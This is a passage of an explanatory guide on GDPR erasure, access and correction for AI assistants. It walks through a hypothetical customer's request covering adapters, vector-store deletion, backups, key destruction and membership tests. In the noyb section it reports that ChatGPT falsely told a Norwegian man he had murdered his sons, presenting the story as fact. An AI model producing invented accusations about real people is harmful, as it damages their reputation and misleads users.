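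In both cases, the company had acted unlawfully on a large scale. But Bogen and colleagues consider deleting an entire model to meet one person's erasure request an extreme and over-broad reading of Article 17, because the model also learned from thousands or millions of other people. An order to delete the model is easier to justify if the developer had no legal basis for most of its training data, or if it ignored requests it could have met.

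An order against the developer also leaves other people's copies of the model in place. A regulator would have to pursue the people who hold them separately, and many may be outside the EU. Deletion is therefore most effective for a model that never left its developer's servers.

For the coffee-machine company, removing the whole adapter may be the simplest first step. The adapter is a 13-megabyte file, and the assistant can run without it. The company could switch it off on the day it receives Anna's request, answer customers with the base model and the manuals for a few hours, and delete the old file once the new adapter has passed its tests.

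## Erasing a person from a vector store

Replacing the adapter leaves Anna's tickets in the assistant's search store, both as text passages and as vectors. Deleting them from the store is easier than changing weights, because an engineer can use a vector's ID to delete that vector without changing the other two million.

The DSK's October 2025 guidance on retrieval systems relies on this difference. Because entries in a vector database are directly addressable, controllers can delete personal data selectively and use ordinary routines to delete records when their retention period ends. The German authorities conclude that controllers can usually fulfil people's rights in the store and the source documents, but that how to do so in language models remains largely unsolved.

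The guidance assumes that one organisation runs the whole system on its own premises. It doesn't discuss how databases delete data, or what happens to cached answers and backups.

### How the index finds a passage

Comparing a question with two million vectors of 1,024 numbers each takes about two billion multiplications. Many stores avoid this with an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph with several layers. AWS's *Running pgvector in production on Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL* explains that the bottom layer contains every vector, with links to its near neighbours, and each higher layer contains a smaller selection with longer links. If one vector in 16 also appears in the next layer up, the company's layers contain 2,000,000 vectors, then 125,000, then about 7,800, 490, 30 and two.

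A search starts at a fixed vector in the top layer and moves to whichever linked vector is closest to the question. When no link leads closer, it drops to the layer below and continues from there. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates and returns the closest ones.

These links make deletion awkward because, as *FreshDiskANN* (2021) points out, a search may have to pass through one vector to reach others. Suppose the only link to a passage about descaling comes from one of Anna's tickets. If the database removes that ticket's vector without repairing the links, the descaling passage stays in the store but no search will find it.

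Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*. They tested a common method that marks a vector as deleted, later gives its slot to a new vector, and reconnects the neighbours. In each round they deleted 5% of a standard dataset and put it back. After about 3,000 rounds, equivalent to replacing the whole dataset about 150 times, searches could no longer reach 3% to 4% of the vectors, and the share of correct results had fallen by about 3%. The company therefore can't refuse to delete a few of Anna's passages on the grounds that its search would suffer.

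### When the vector is really gone

Repairing the graph takes work, so many databases first mark a vector as deleted. Searches leave it out of their results, but it stays in the files until a later clean-up. The table covers two vector databases, Qdrant and Weaviate; pgvector, which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database; FAISS, a search library; and Lucene, which many companies use for keyword search. It draws on Qdrant's *Optimizer*, Weaviate's *Vector index*, the pgvector manual distributed by Debian, *Ghost Vectors* and Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*.

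| Software | Effect of a deletion | What removes the data |
|---|---|---|
| Qdrant | Marks the entry | A rebuild of its segment, for example once more than 20% of the segment's entries are marked |
| Weaviate | Adds a marker called a tombstone | An index clean-up, every 300 seconds by default |
| pgvector | Leaves a dead entry | PostgreSQL's clean-up routine, which "can take a while" for HNSW |
| FAISS, standard HNSW index | Not available | Building a new index |
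| Lucene | Marks the document | A merge of its segment with others |

A 20% threshold is a poor fit for individual erasure requests. If a Qdrant segment holds 250,000 passages, more than 50,000 must be deleted before that rule triggers a rebuild, and Anna's request may cover only a dozen. Qdrant may rebuild the segment sooner for another reason, and every rebuild removes the entries marked as deleted. The company can also trigger a rebuild by changing the index settings, because Qdrant then rebuilds segments that no longer match them.

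Weaviate's five-minute default is much better for Anna. But operators of very large stores can make clean-up wait for a minimum number of deletions, and Weaviate suggests a million where one part of the store holds 300 million objects. Disk space may take longer to clear than the index. In a thread on Weaviate's forum, *Volume and objects size going up instead of down*, a user who had deleted more than half the objects reported that disk use rose from about 160 to 185 gigabytes and stayed there for a week. This is a reason to check whether deleted text is still on disk, though it doesn't prove that any particular text survived.

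A marked vector may still be readable by anyone who can open the files. *Ghost Vectors* reports a test in which 500 of 5,000 Wikipedia passages were deleted from ChromaDB, another vector database. The database then returned nothing for them, but all 500 vectors could still be read, essentially unchanged, from the index file. In a separate test on 98 biographies of living people, vec2text recovered 25.5% of the personal names from deleted vectors. The inversion model had been trained on similar text, and it recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes without further training, so the figure is a weak guide to how many names could be recovered from support tickets.

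Rebuilding the index removes marked vectors from the live files, but AWS advises allowing hours for a large index, and searches may slow down during the rebuild. In a Qdrant test, the median search took 780 milliseconds while the database was building the graph and 4.3 milliseconds afterwards. Newer methods repair the graph after each deletion, but according to *MERIT* (2026) they need extra searches and can miss links that still point to the deleted vector.

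A small store can avoid the problem by doing without an index. AWS considers an index unnecessary for about 10,000 to 50,000 vectors, because the database can compare the query with every vector. The camera company Ring searches without an index at a much larger scale by giving each user a separate partition of about one gigabyte. The coffee-machine company could keep its manuals in a shared HNSW index and each customer's correspondence in a small partition without one. Deleting Anna's partition would then leave the shared graph unchanged.

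### Replicas and backups

Replicas are live copies of a database that share its workload or take over if it fails. Deletions reach them too, sometimes after a delay. Backups and snapshots preserve an earlier state, so later deletions don't affect them. According to the pgvector manual, the extension uses PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, a running record of changes, to update replicas and to restore the database to an earlier moment. The company can therefore use an archive of that log to restore Anna's vectors until it deletes the relevant part.

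The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on a coordinated review by 32 data protection authorities, in which 764 controllers answered a questionnaire. Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for applying erasure requests to backups and waited for new ones to overwrite the old. The authorities used different methods to choose whom to ask, so the results don't measure how common the problem is across Europe.

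The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is sometimes unwise, since a company may need it intact after a ransomware attack. In that case, the controller should keep track of erasure requests and reapply them to any system it restores. It should also verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", but the EDPB has not yet explained what that means for backups and may issue guidance. If the company keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, Anna's passages will remain in its backups for 30 days after it deletes them from the live store.

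Some controllers in the review said they anonymised data instead of deleting it, but they had only masked or pseudonymised it, which the EDPB says does not meet the GDPR's requirements. The company would make the same mistake if it removed Anna's customer number from her passages but kept the text and vectors.

### Anna's request, step by step

The company may need a few days to decide whether it must keep any of Anna's data. The EDPB suggests restricting the processing in such cases, so an engineer first configures the search component to skip every passage with Anna's customer number.

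Next, the company has to find everything about her. Suppose the software split her three tickets into eight passages, two of which refer to her only as "the customer". If the store records the ticket number with each passage, one query finds all eight. Without that number, the engineer has to split and embed the tickets again and look for matching vectors.

Passages about Anna in other documents are harder to find. The engineer searches the text for her name, likely misspellings, e-mail address, telephone number, street, order number and the serial number of her machine. The serial number search finds a technician's report about a cracked pump housing that doesn't name her. A similarity search with the wording of her complaints finds a staff note about "the lady who rang twice about the leak". Somebody has to read these results, because thousands of other passages are also about leaks, and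 the company may still miss a passage about her.

The eleventh passage comes from an internal e-mail: "Keller, Brandt and Osei all have leaks after using the new descaling tablets. Send Keller a pump first." Deleting it would also remove information about Brandt and Osei, who haven't asked for erasure, and perhaps evidence that Brandt needs for a warranty claim. The company can rewrite it as "Three customers have leaks after using the new descaling tablets", which keeps what the assistant needs. If a warranty claim depends on the names, Brandt's and Osei's can stay in a restricted claims file. The engineer must embed the new sentence and delete the old vector, because changing only the text would leave a vector computed from Keller's name.

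The company then deletes the other ten passages along with their vectors. If the assistant also uses a keyword index, "Lindenweg" may remain in the index's list of terms until the next merge. Passages often overlap, so the engineer also checks the passages before and after each one for a repeated sentence.

Cached answers are easy to overlook. To save computing time, an assistant may store its answer to a common question and reuse it for similar ones. If the company has recorded which passages each cached answer drew on, it can delete the answers that used Anna's. Otherwise it should empty the cache, which only slows some answers until the cache fills again. Logs of other customers' conversations may also contain Anna's passages. The company could have avoided most of those copies by logging passage numbers instead of full text, although the assistant's answers may still repeat what the passages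 said.

The next synchronisation could undo the erasure. Every night, a program copies new and changed documents from the helpdesk and mail server into the store. The company should pause the program, delete the tickets at the source, delete the passages from the store, and then restart the program. If tax law requires the company to keep an e-mail with Anna's invoice, the program needs a list of the numbers of documents it must not import. That list won't block a copy that somebody forwards later, because the copy will have a new number.

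Finally, the company tests the result. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) made 270 test deletions across five databases, waiting a few seconds where a database needed time to update. No deleted record appeared among the first 40 results. The company can likewise search for Anna's name, her address and sentences from her tickets. It should test the search component directly, because the assistant might answer from the base model's memory.

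An HNSW index can contain vectors that no search reaches, so an empty search result does not prove that Anna's data is gone. The engineer should also request each old passage by its number, look for Anna's customer number on every replica, and check that the clean-up has run. A trial restore of last week's backup would show whether the company's procedure deletes her data again.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues also found that search results changed more when they deleted the top result than when they deleted a similar record further down. They argue that this shows a deleted record still influences searches. But removing the first of five results always brings in a new fifth one, so the same change would appear after a perfect deletion and isn't evidence that the company has failed to erase Anna.

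### Links, expiry dates and deletion logs

Most of the effort in erasing Anna's data goes into finding it. Under Article 25 the company should prepare for this when it builds the store, by linking each vector to its source document and to everyone the passage concerns. The e-mail about descaling tablets needs three such links. But the software that creates the links may miss some, for example by failing to connect a serial number to Anna. The links also show who appears in which documents, so the company should restrict access to them.

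An expiry date on each passage limits how much is left to erase. Weaviate made automatic expiry generally available in version 1.36. The expiry date should be based on the original document's date, because a period that starts at import would restart whenever the nightly program copied the ticket. One controller in the EDPB's review applied its longest retention period to everything, and carelessly set expiry dates would have the same result. An expired passage may also stay on disk until the next clean-up, like any other deleted passage.

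The company needs a deletion log to reapply requests after restoring a backup and to prove that it acted. The log can consist of ticket and passage numbers, the date and the test results, with none of the deleted text. If the company also has to recognise Anna's telephone number in future imports, it might store a hash, a code computed from the number. An ordinary hash gives little protection, because a computer can try all 100 million eight-digit numbers in seconds. A hash that also depends on a secret key is safer, but it is still personal data for the company, which has the key. The company therefore also needs a date for deleting the log.

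### Destroying a key

Encryption can help with copies that are hard to edit. The company encrypts each customer's data with a separate key and destroys Anna's key when she asks for erasure. Every copy that exists only in encrypted form, including those in old backups, then becomes unreadable.

This works for passages and logs, because the assistant can decrypt a passage after the search has found it. But the database needs readable versions of the searchable vectors to compare them, so destroying Anna's key leaves her vectors readable in the index and in any backup of it.

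*Ghost Vectors* proposes encrypting a person's vectors at the moment of deletion and then discarding the key. In tests, this took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and vec2text recovered nothing from the encrypted versions. But anyone who had copied the vectors before encryption could still invert them. The encrypted vectors also remained in the graph, and the share of correct results among the top ten fell to 90.4%.

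The key also has to be destroyed completely. SQLite, a small database that the researchers considered for storing keys, doesn't immediately overwrite a deleted row, so someone with the database file may be able to recover the key. They may also be able to recover it from a backup of the key store. If a passage is about Anna, Brandt and Osei, the company would have to remove Anna's details and encrypt the new version before destroying her key. Otherwise, Brandt and Osei might lose their data.

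The company could leave the searchable index out of its backups. It would back up the vectors separately, encrypted with each customer's key, and build a new index from them after a failure. Once it had destroyed Anna's key, a restore could not bring her vectors back. Rebuilding the index would make the interruption longer. The company must also still delete her readable vectors from the live store.

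## Answering access and correction requests

Anna asked the coffee-machine company what data it holds on her and asked it to delete that data. The company should answer the first request before deleting anything, because it can't copy data it has deleted. Article 15 entitles her to a free copy and, if the data didn't come from her, to any information the company has about its source. The copy must not harm other people's rights, such as other customers' privacy, but under Recital 63 the company can't use such concerns to refuse her all information.

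### What counts as a copy

The Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what counts as a copy of personal data in *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), case C-487/21. A man had asked CRIF, an agency that assesses creditworthiness, for the e-mails and database extracts containing his data. CRIF sent him a summary list, and Austria's regulator thought that was enough. The court held that a copy is a faithful reproduction, so a general description or a list of categories isn't one. It also treated information that a controller derives from someone's data, such as a credit assessment, as that person's data. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-487/21* (2023), a press release, adds that the reproduction must be intelligible. People can have extracts or whole documents if they need them to exercise their rights effectively.

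The company can easily reproduce an embedding of 1,536 numbers faithfully, but Anna would get about five pages of decimals she couldn't understand. She could understand the passage it was made from, but sending only the passage would hide the fact that the company also made a numerical version. On datenrecht.ch's reading, the ruling requires extracts when a person needs context to understand the data, for example when the data is derived or free text. The company should therefore send the passage, explain that its search software uses a numerical version, and offer the numbers as a file. If it had deleted the passages and kept only the embeddings, it would have to run an inversion attack on them to produce anything readable.

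For the stored text, the company should send whole tickets, because a fragment that mentions only "the customer" is hard to understand alone. It would black out Brandt's and Osei's names in the e-mail about descaling tablets. The CNIL recommends including annotations and metadata in copies of training data, so Anna should see the label if an employee marked her ticket "difficult customer".

Sending a copy of the model's weights would not be a sensible way to answer an access request. No subset of the adapter's 6.6 million numbers is Anna's data, and the whole file might let her generate other customers' addresses. The CNIL instead expects a controller that finds memorised data to report the results of its investigation, with examples of outputs that contain the person's data. A controller that can neither confirm nor rule out memorisation should say so. Controllers should also tell the person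 who receives the model, how long they will keep it and, if another firm developed it, where it came from.

Providing examples of outputs is a practical solution, but they are only a sample, and the court requires a reproduction of all the data. A controller could argue that nobody can currently do better, but the CNIL accepts that argument only while it remains true.

### People the controller cannot find

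Article 11 limits people's rights under Articles 15 to 20, which include access and correction. The limit applies only to controllers whose purposes don't require them to know who is in their data, and they must demonstrate that they cannot identify the person making the request.

The CNIL says a developer that blurs faces in a set of street photographs to minimise data doesn't have to keep the originals in case someone asks for a copy. This rule makes good sense for such photographs. People can still help the developer find them in the dataset, for instance by sending a picture or the username they post under. The CNIL recommends telling people in advance what information would help, and the developer may use what they send only to handle the request.

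The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI gave this kind of answer. In June 2023, someone asked for a copy of all their personal data used to train any OpenAI model, and later complained to the Dutch regulator. OpenAI replied in autumn 2024 that its training data had no index by person. It said it could search for a verified identifier, such as an e-mail address, and had found no match, but that such a search would not reveal every mention of the person. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs.

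The complainant had objected that the data was still not easily accessible, but did not respond to the regulator's last enquiry. The regulator therefore closed the case as settled, without ruling on whether OpenAI's answer satisfied Article 15. The record mentions no test of the models themselves.

Critics such as Ruschemeier object that developers should not benefit from a design that makes people unfindable. The objection is strong if others can still find them. Blurring a face hides it from everyone, but a model may give a person's address to any stranger who types their name. The developer can type the name too, so it can't claim to be unable to find them.

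The objection is weaker for training data. A searchable index of everyone mentioned in trillions of words of web text would make requests easier to answer, but it would also be a powerful tool for looking people up. The CNIL suggests indexing the addresses of scraped pages instead. Anna could send the link to her coffee forum post, and the developer could check whether it had collected that page. The GDPR does not require developers to keep every page address, but the CNIL expects them to document their sources under data protection by design.

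### Searching a model for one person

If the developer still has the training data, the CNIL suggests first finding the person's data there and then testing whether the model reproduces it. Otherwise, the developer can choose its questions using what it knows about the kinds of data involved. The CNIL recommends a standard set of prompts for this, and the person can contribute prompts that have revealed her data before. Testers should switch off web search and document retrieval, or they may attribute to the model something that those tools found.

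Staufer's method, which compares the probabilities of true and false values, is more systematic than asking questions. His dataset, WikiMem, contains 5,650 sentence templates for 243 kinds of fact in Wikidata, an open database. These facts range from occupation to blood type and criminal convictions. Staufer tested five of these kinds of fact (occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship) for 100 people with a large web presence and 100 with a small one. He expressed each fact in 11 ways and checked whether the true value ranked above 100 alternatives.

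Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had an average memorisation rate of 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. These rates measure how consistently the model ranked the true value first across different wordings. When one successful wording was enough to count a fact as memorised, the rate for well-known people exceeded 80% for every kind of fact. Staufer suggests that this more lenient count may be closer to the GDPR's test, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works. But it also includes more lucky guesses. A true value with a 1% chance of ranking first by luck would rank first at least once in 11 independent attempts about 10% of the time.

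The method has several limits for someone like Anna:

- **Namesakes.** There may be hundreds of Anna Kellers, and the model may have learned another one's occupation. Staufer tried adding up to four facts about the person to each sentence to make clear whom he meant. This lowered the memorisation rates in every model, so a more precise question may miss something that a vague one finds.
- **Inference.** A model can guess from "Anna Keller" that she is a woman who speaks German. Staufer corrects for this with similar-looking names, but his examples for "Jane Doe" are "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". "Enaj" doesn't suggest a woman as "Jane" does, so the correction probably misses some inferences.
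- **Obscurity.** Even the lesser-known people in the study had Wikidata entries. Most private individuals don't.
- **Known answers.** The tester needs the true value to recognise it. Anna would have to disclose her blood type to find out whether the model had learned it.

Testing all 243 kinds of fact with 11 wordings and 101 values would mean scoring about 270,000 sentences for one person, not counting the corrections. The company can score far fewer for its adapter, because it knows which facts about Anna were in the tickets.

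### Whether a test can prove that a model was trained on her data

A developer may deny having used someone's data, or may no longer have the training files. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that, for large commercial models, membership inference can't prove that the data was used.

Proving that a developer trained a model on a particular record requires a test with a known false-positive rate, meaning the chance of a positive result when the developer had not used the record. Measuring that rate would require training the same model many times without the record. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training.

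Researchers have tried to use other texts as a control. Articles published after training ended are certainly not in the training data, but they cover later events, and a model's output may differ for that reason alone. Unpublished drafts of the same text seem better, but they can still mislead because the training data may include other writing about the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter, but not on the books, would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter".

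They accept proof from long passages that a model reproduces, from watermarks hidden in text before publication, and from random codes called canaries. Suppose Anna had put a random six-digit code under her forum posts. She could later have the model rank all one million possible codes by probability. If $N$ is the number of possible codes, the chance that hers lands among the top $k$ without having influenced the training is

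$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

A place in the top 10,000 would therefore have a false-positive rate of at most 1%. This holds only if Anna chose the code at random and nobody else's text depended on it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that read naturally but are easy for a model to memorise. Anna has to plant either kind of canary before training. The company could likewise add invented customers with random house numbers to its training file and test the adapter for them.

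Later work mostly supports Zhang and colleagues on single documents but gives more promising results for collections. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model with a billion weights. They randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs to add to the training data. The original model was trained on the same data except for these substitutions, so it was an almost ideal control.

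The main test detected 3.8% of previously unseen documents that had been added to the training data once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one in ten of the documents tested had been in the training data, only about 30% of those the test flagged would be correct matches. Refinements that need more information about the models and the type of document raised the share detected to as much as 31.4%. Tests without a control model did little better than chance.

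For collections, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. Repetition also helped. The test detected most individual scientific papers once the model had trained on them between four and eight times. Anna's single forum post is a poor candidate for this test, but an author with dozens of articles might get useful evidence from it if she has comparable unused texts and a suitable control model.

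*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard tests confuse a record with close variants of it. This confusion matters less for an access request than for a copyright claim, because a quoted version of Anna's complaint is still about her. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how someone can make a test give false results by planting text on the web.

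Anna doesn't have to prove anything to the coffee-machine company, because it has her tickets and knows that it used them. Unlike outsiders, the company can also train an adapter without her tickets, which takes two hours, and compare the probability each version assigns to her address.

### The wrong birth date and the invented murder

noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT's answers. The first, from April 2024, concerns a public figure for whom ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him that it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not given him proper access to his data.

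The Austrian regulator tried to get the parties to settle. In September 2024 it decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the Irish regulator passed the case to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but his home town and the number of his sons were correct. After OpenAI sent him a standard reply, noyb (2025) alleged a breach of the accuracy principle. It asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him, and restrict the processing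 of his data during the investigation.

noyb argued that the company's American arm controlled the model, so Norway could handle the case itself. The Irish regulator nevertheless became the lead authority, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

OpenAI has since added web searches to ChatGPT, and noyb accepts that this may make the false story less likely to appear. A search gives the model better material for its answer, but the weights may still make the story likely when search is off. The original conversation also remained available.

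Poland's regulator opened an investigation in 2023 after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about invented biographical details, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Italy's fine against OpenAI has been annulled, so developers have little case law on what correcting a model requires.

### Whether an invented statement is personal data

OpenAI's duty to correct the murder story depends on whether the story is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article, Jansen and the lawyer Per Meyerdierks argue that this depends on whether a statement appears fictional or factual. They point out that the model generates an invented statement as new text, using the same ability that makes the model useful, rather than copying an error from its training data.

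The origin of a statement is a weak reason to exclude it from the definition of personal data, though. The Court of Justice reads "any information" in that definition broadly enough to include opinions and results that a controller derives from other data. Article 16 also gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, which would be pointless if the GDPR didn't cover inaccurate statements. The EDPB also accepts that personal data inferred by a model may be wrong.

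Whether the output appears factual is a better test, because it separates an answer to "Who is Anna Keller?" from a ghost story that a user asked for. The murder story would be personal data on this test, since ChatGPT presented it as fact and combined it with true details that identified Holmen. But text that looks fictional in a chat can look factual in a screenshot. A story that gives Anna's full name and street and makes her a poisoner could harm her even if its first reader knew it was invented. Under the court's case law, information can relate to someone through its effect as well as its content, so a fictional tone shouldn't by itself decide whether a story is personal data.

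A false answer about a person can be personal data even if the model's weights don't contain that falsehood. The CNIL points out that a model may produce such an answer from correlations in other people's data. In that case there is no training record to correct or delete, so the controller has to change how the system answers.

### Correcting one fact in the weights

A customer database can store Anna's date of birth once and calculate her age from it, so if an employee corrects the date, the age changes too. A language model has no single entry to correct. Training on "born in 1979", "aged 45" and "left school in 1997" adjusts the weights for each sentence, and nothing forces the resulting answers to agree. An engineer who makes the model output "1981" after "Anna was born in" may therefore leave its answers about her age and school year unchanged. Asking the model who was born in 1979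 may also still produce Anna's name.

When Nolte and colleagues edited a model to change the US president's name, the change didn't carry over to a reworded question. Staufer's results also suggest that one test sentence isn't enough, since the same model could rank a fact first in one wording and miss it in another. He cites 2024 research by Cohen and colleagues on the "ripple effects" of such edits, and warns that connections between facts make it hard to confirm that information has gone.

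A controller that edits weights should therefore test several wordings of the corrected fact, other facts that follow from it, and some unrelated facts that should stay the same. For Holmen, it would have to ask the model about his sons, his criminal record and well-known Norwegian murder cases, as well as his name.

Retraining on corrected data is more thorough, and the CNIL considers it the most effective way to rectify a model. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model may still guess. A filter can block a false date but doesn't supply the right one. That may be enough for Holmen if he only wants the story to stop appearing, but not for a politician who wants voters to find her correct voting record. For a hosted chatbot, the operator could keep a short list of verified corrections and add the relevant one to the prompt. That list is itself personal data, and it doesn't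 correct the output of copies of the weights that run elsewhere.

Article 5 requires controllers to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. If a system falsely accuses someone of murder and the operator could at least block the claim that day, failing to act is hard to defend as reasonable. The case for retraining a large base model to fix a wrong birth date is much weaker.

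### What the company can tell Anna

The company should first check that the request comes from Anna, since her former partner could use one to get her new address. The CNIL allows a controller to demand proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts. Replying to the e-mail address on her tickets will often be enough.

The company must answer within a month, and the table shows what it could tell her today. Its answer about the base model is the least satisfactory, because the other firm has the training data. If the company finds no data about her, it should describe what it tested rather than claim that the model holds none.

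| Place | What Anna can get | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training files | Her three tickets with any labels, and confirmation that the company trained on them | The company corrects the source and every copy it keeps |
| Base weights | The developer's name, the results of prompts about her, and a warning that memorisation remains possible | She asks the developer, and the company blocks the false answer meanwhile |
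| Adapter | Whether it completes her address or other details, with example outputs | The company retrains it on corrected or cleaned tickets |
| Vectors | An explanation of their purpose, and the numbers as a file if she wants them | The company embeds the corrected passage and deletes the old vector |
| Stored passages | The text of all 11 passages, without other customers' names | The company corrects the source document and the passage |
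| Logs | Her own chats, and her details from other customers' chats without those customers' identities | The company adds a correction, because the log must still show what the assistant said |
| Backups | How long the company keeps them, and a copy of anything about her that the live system no longer has | The company reapplies the correction after any restore |
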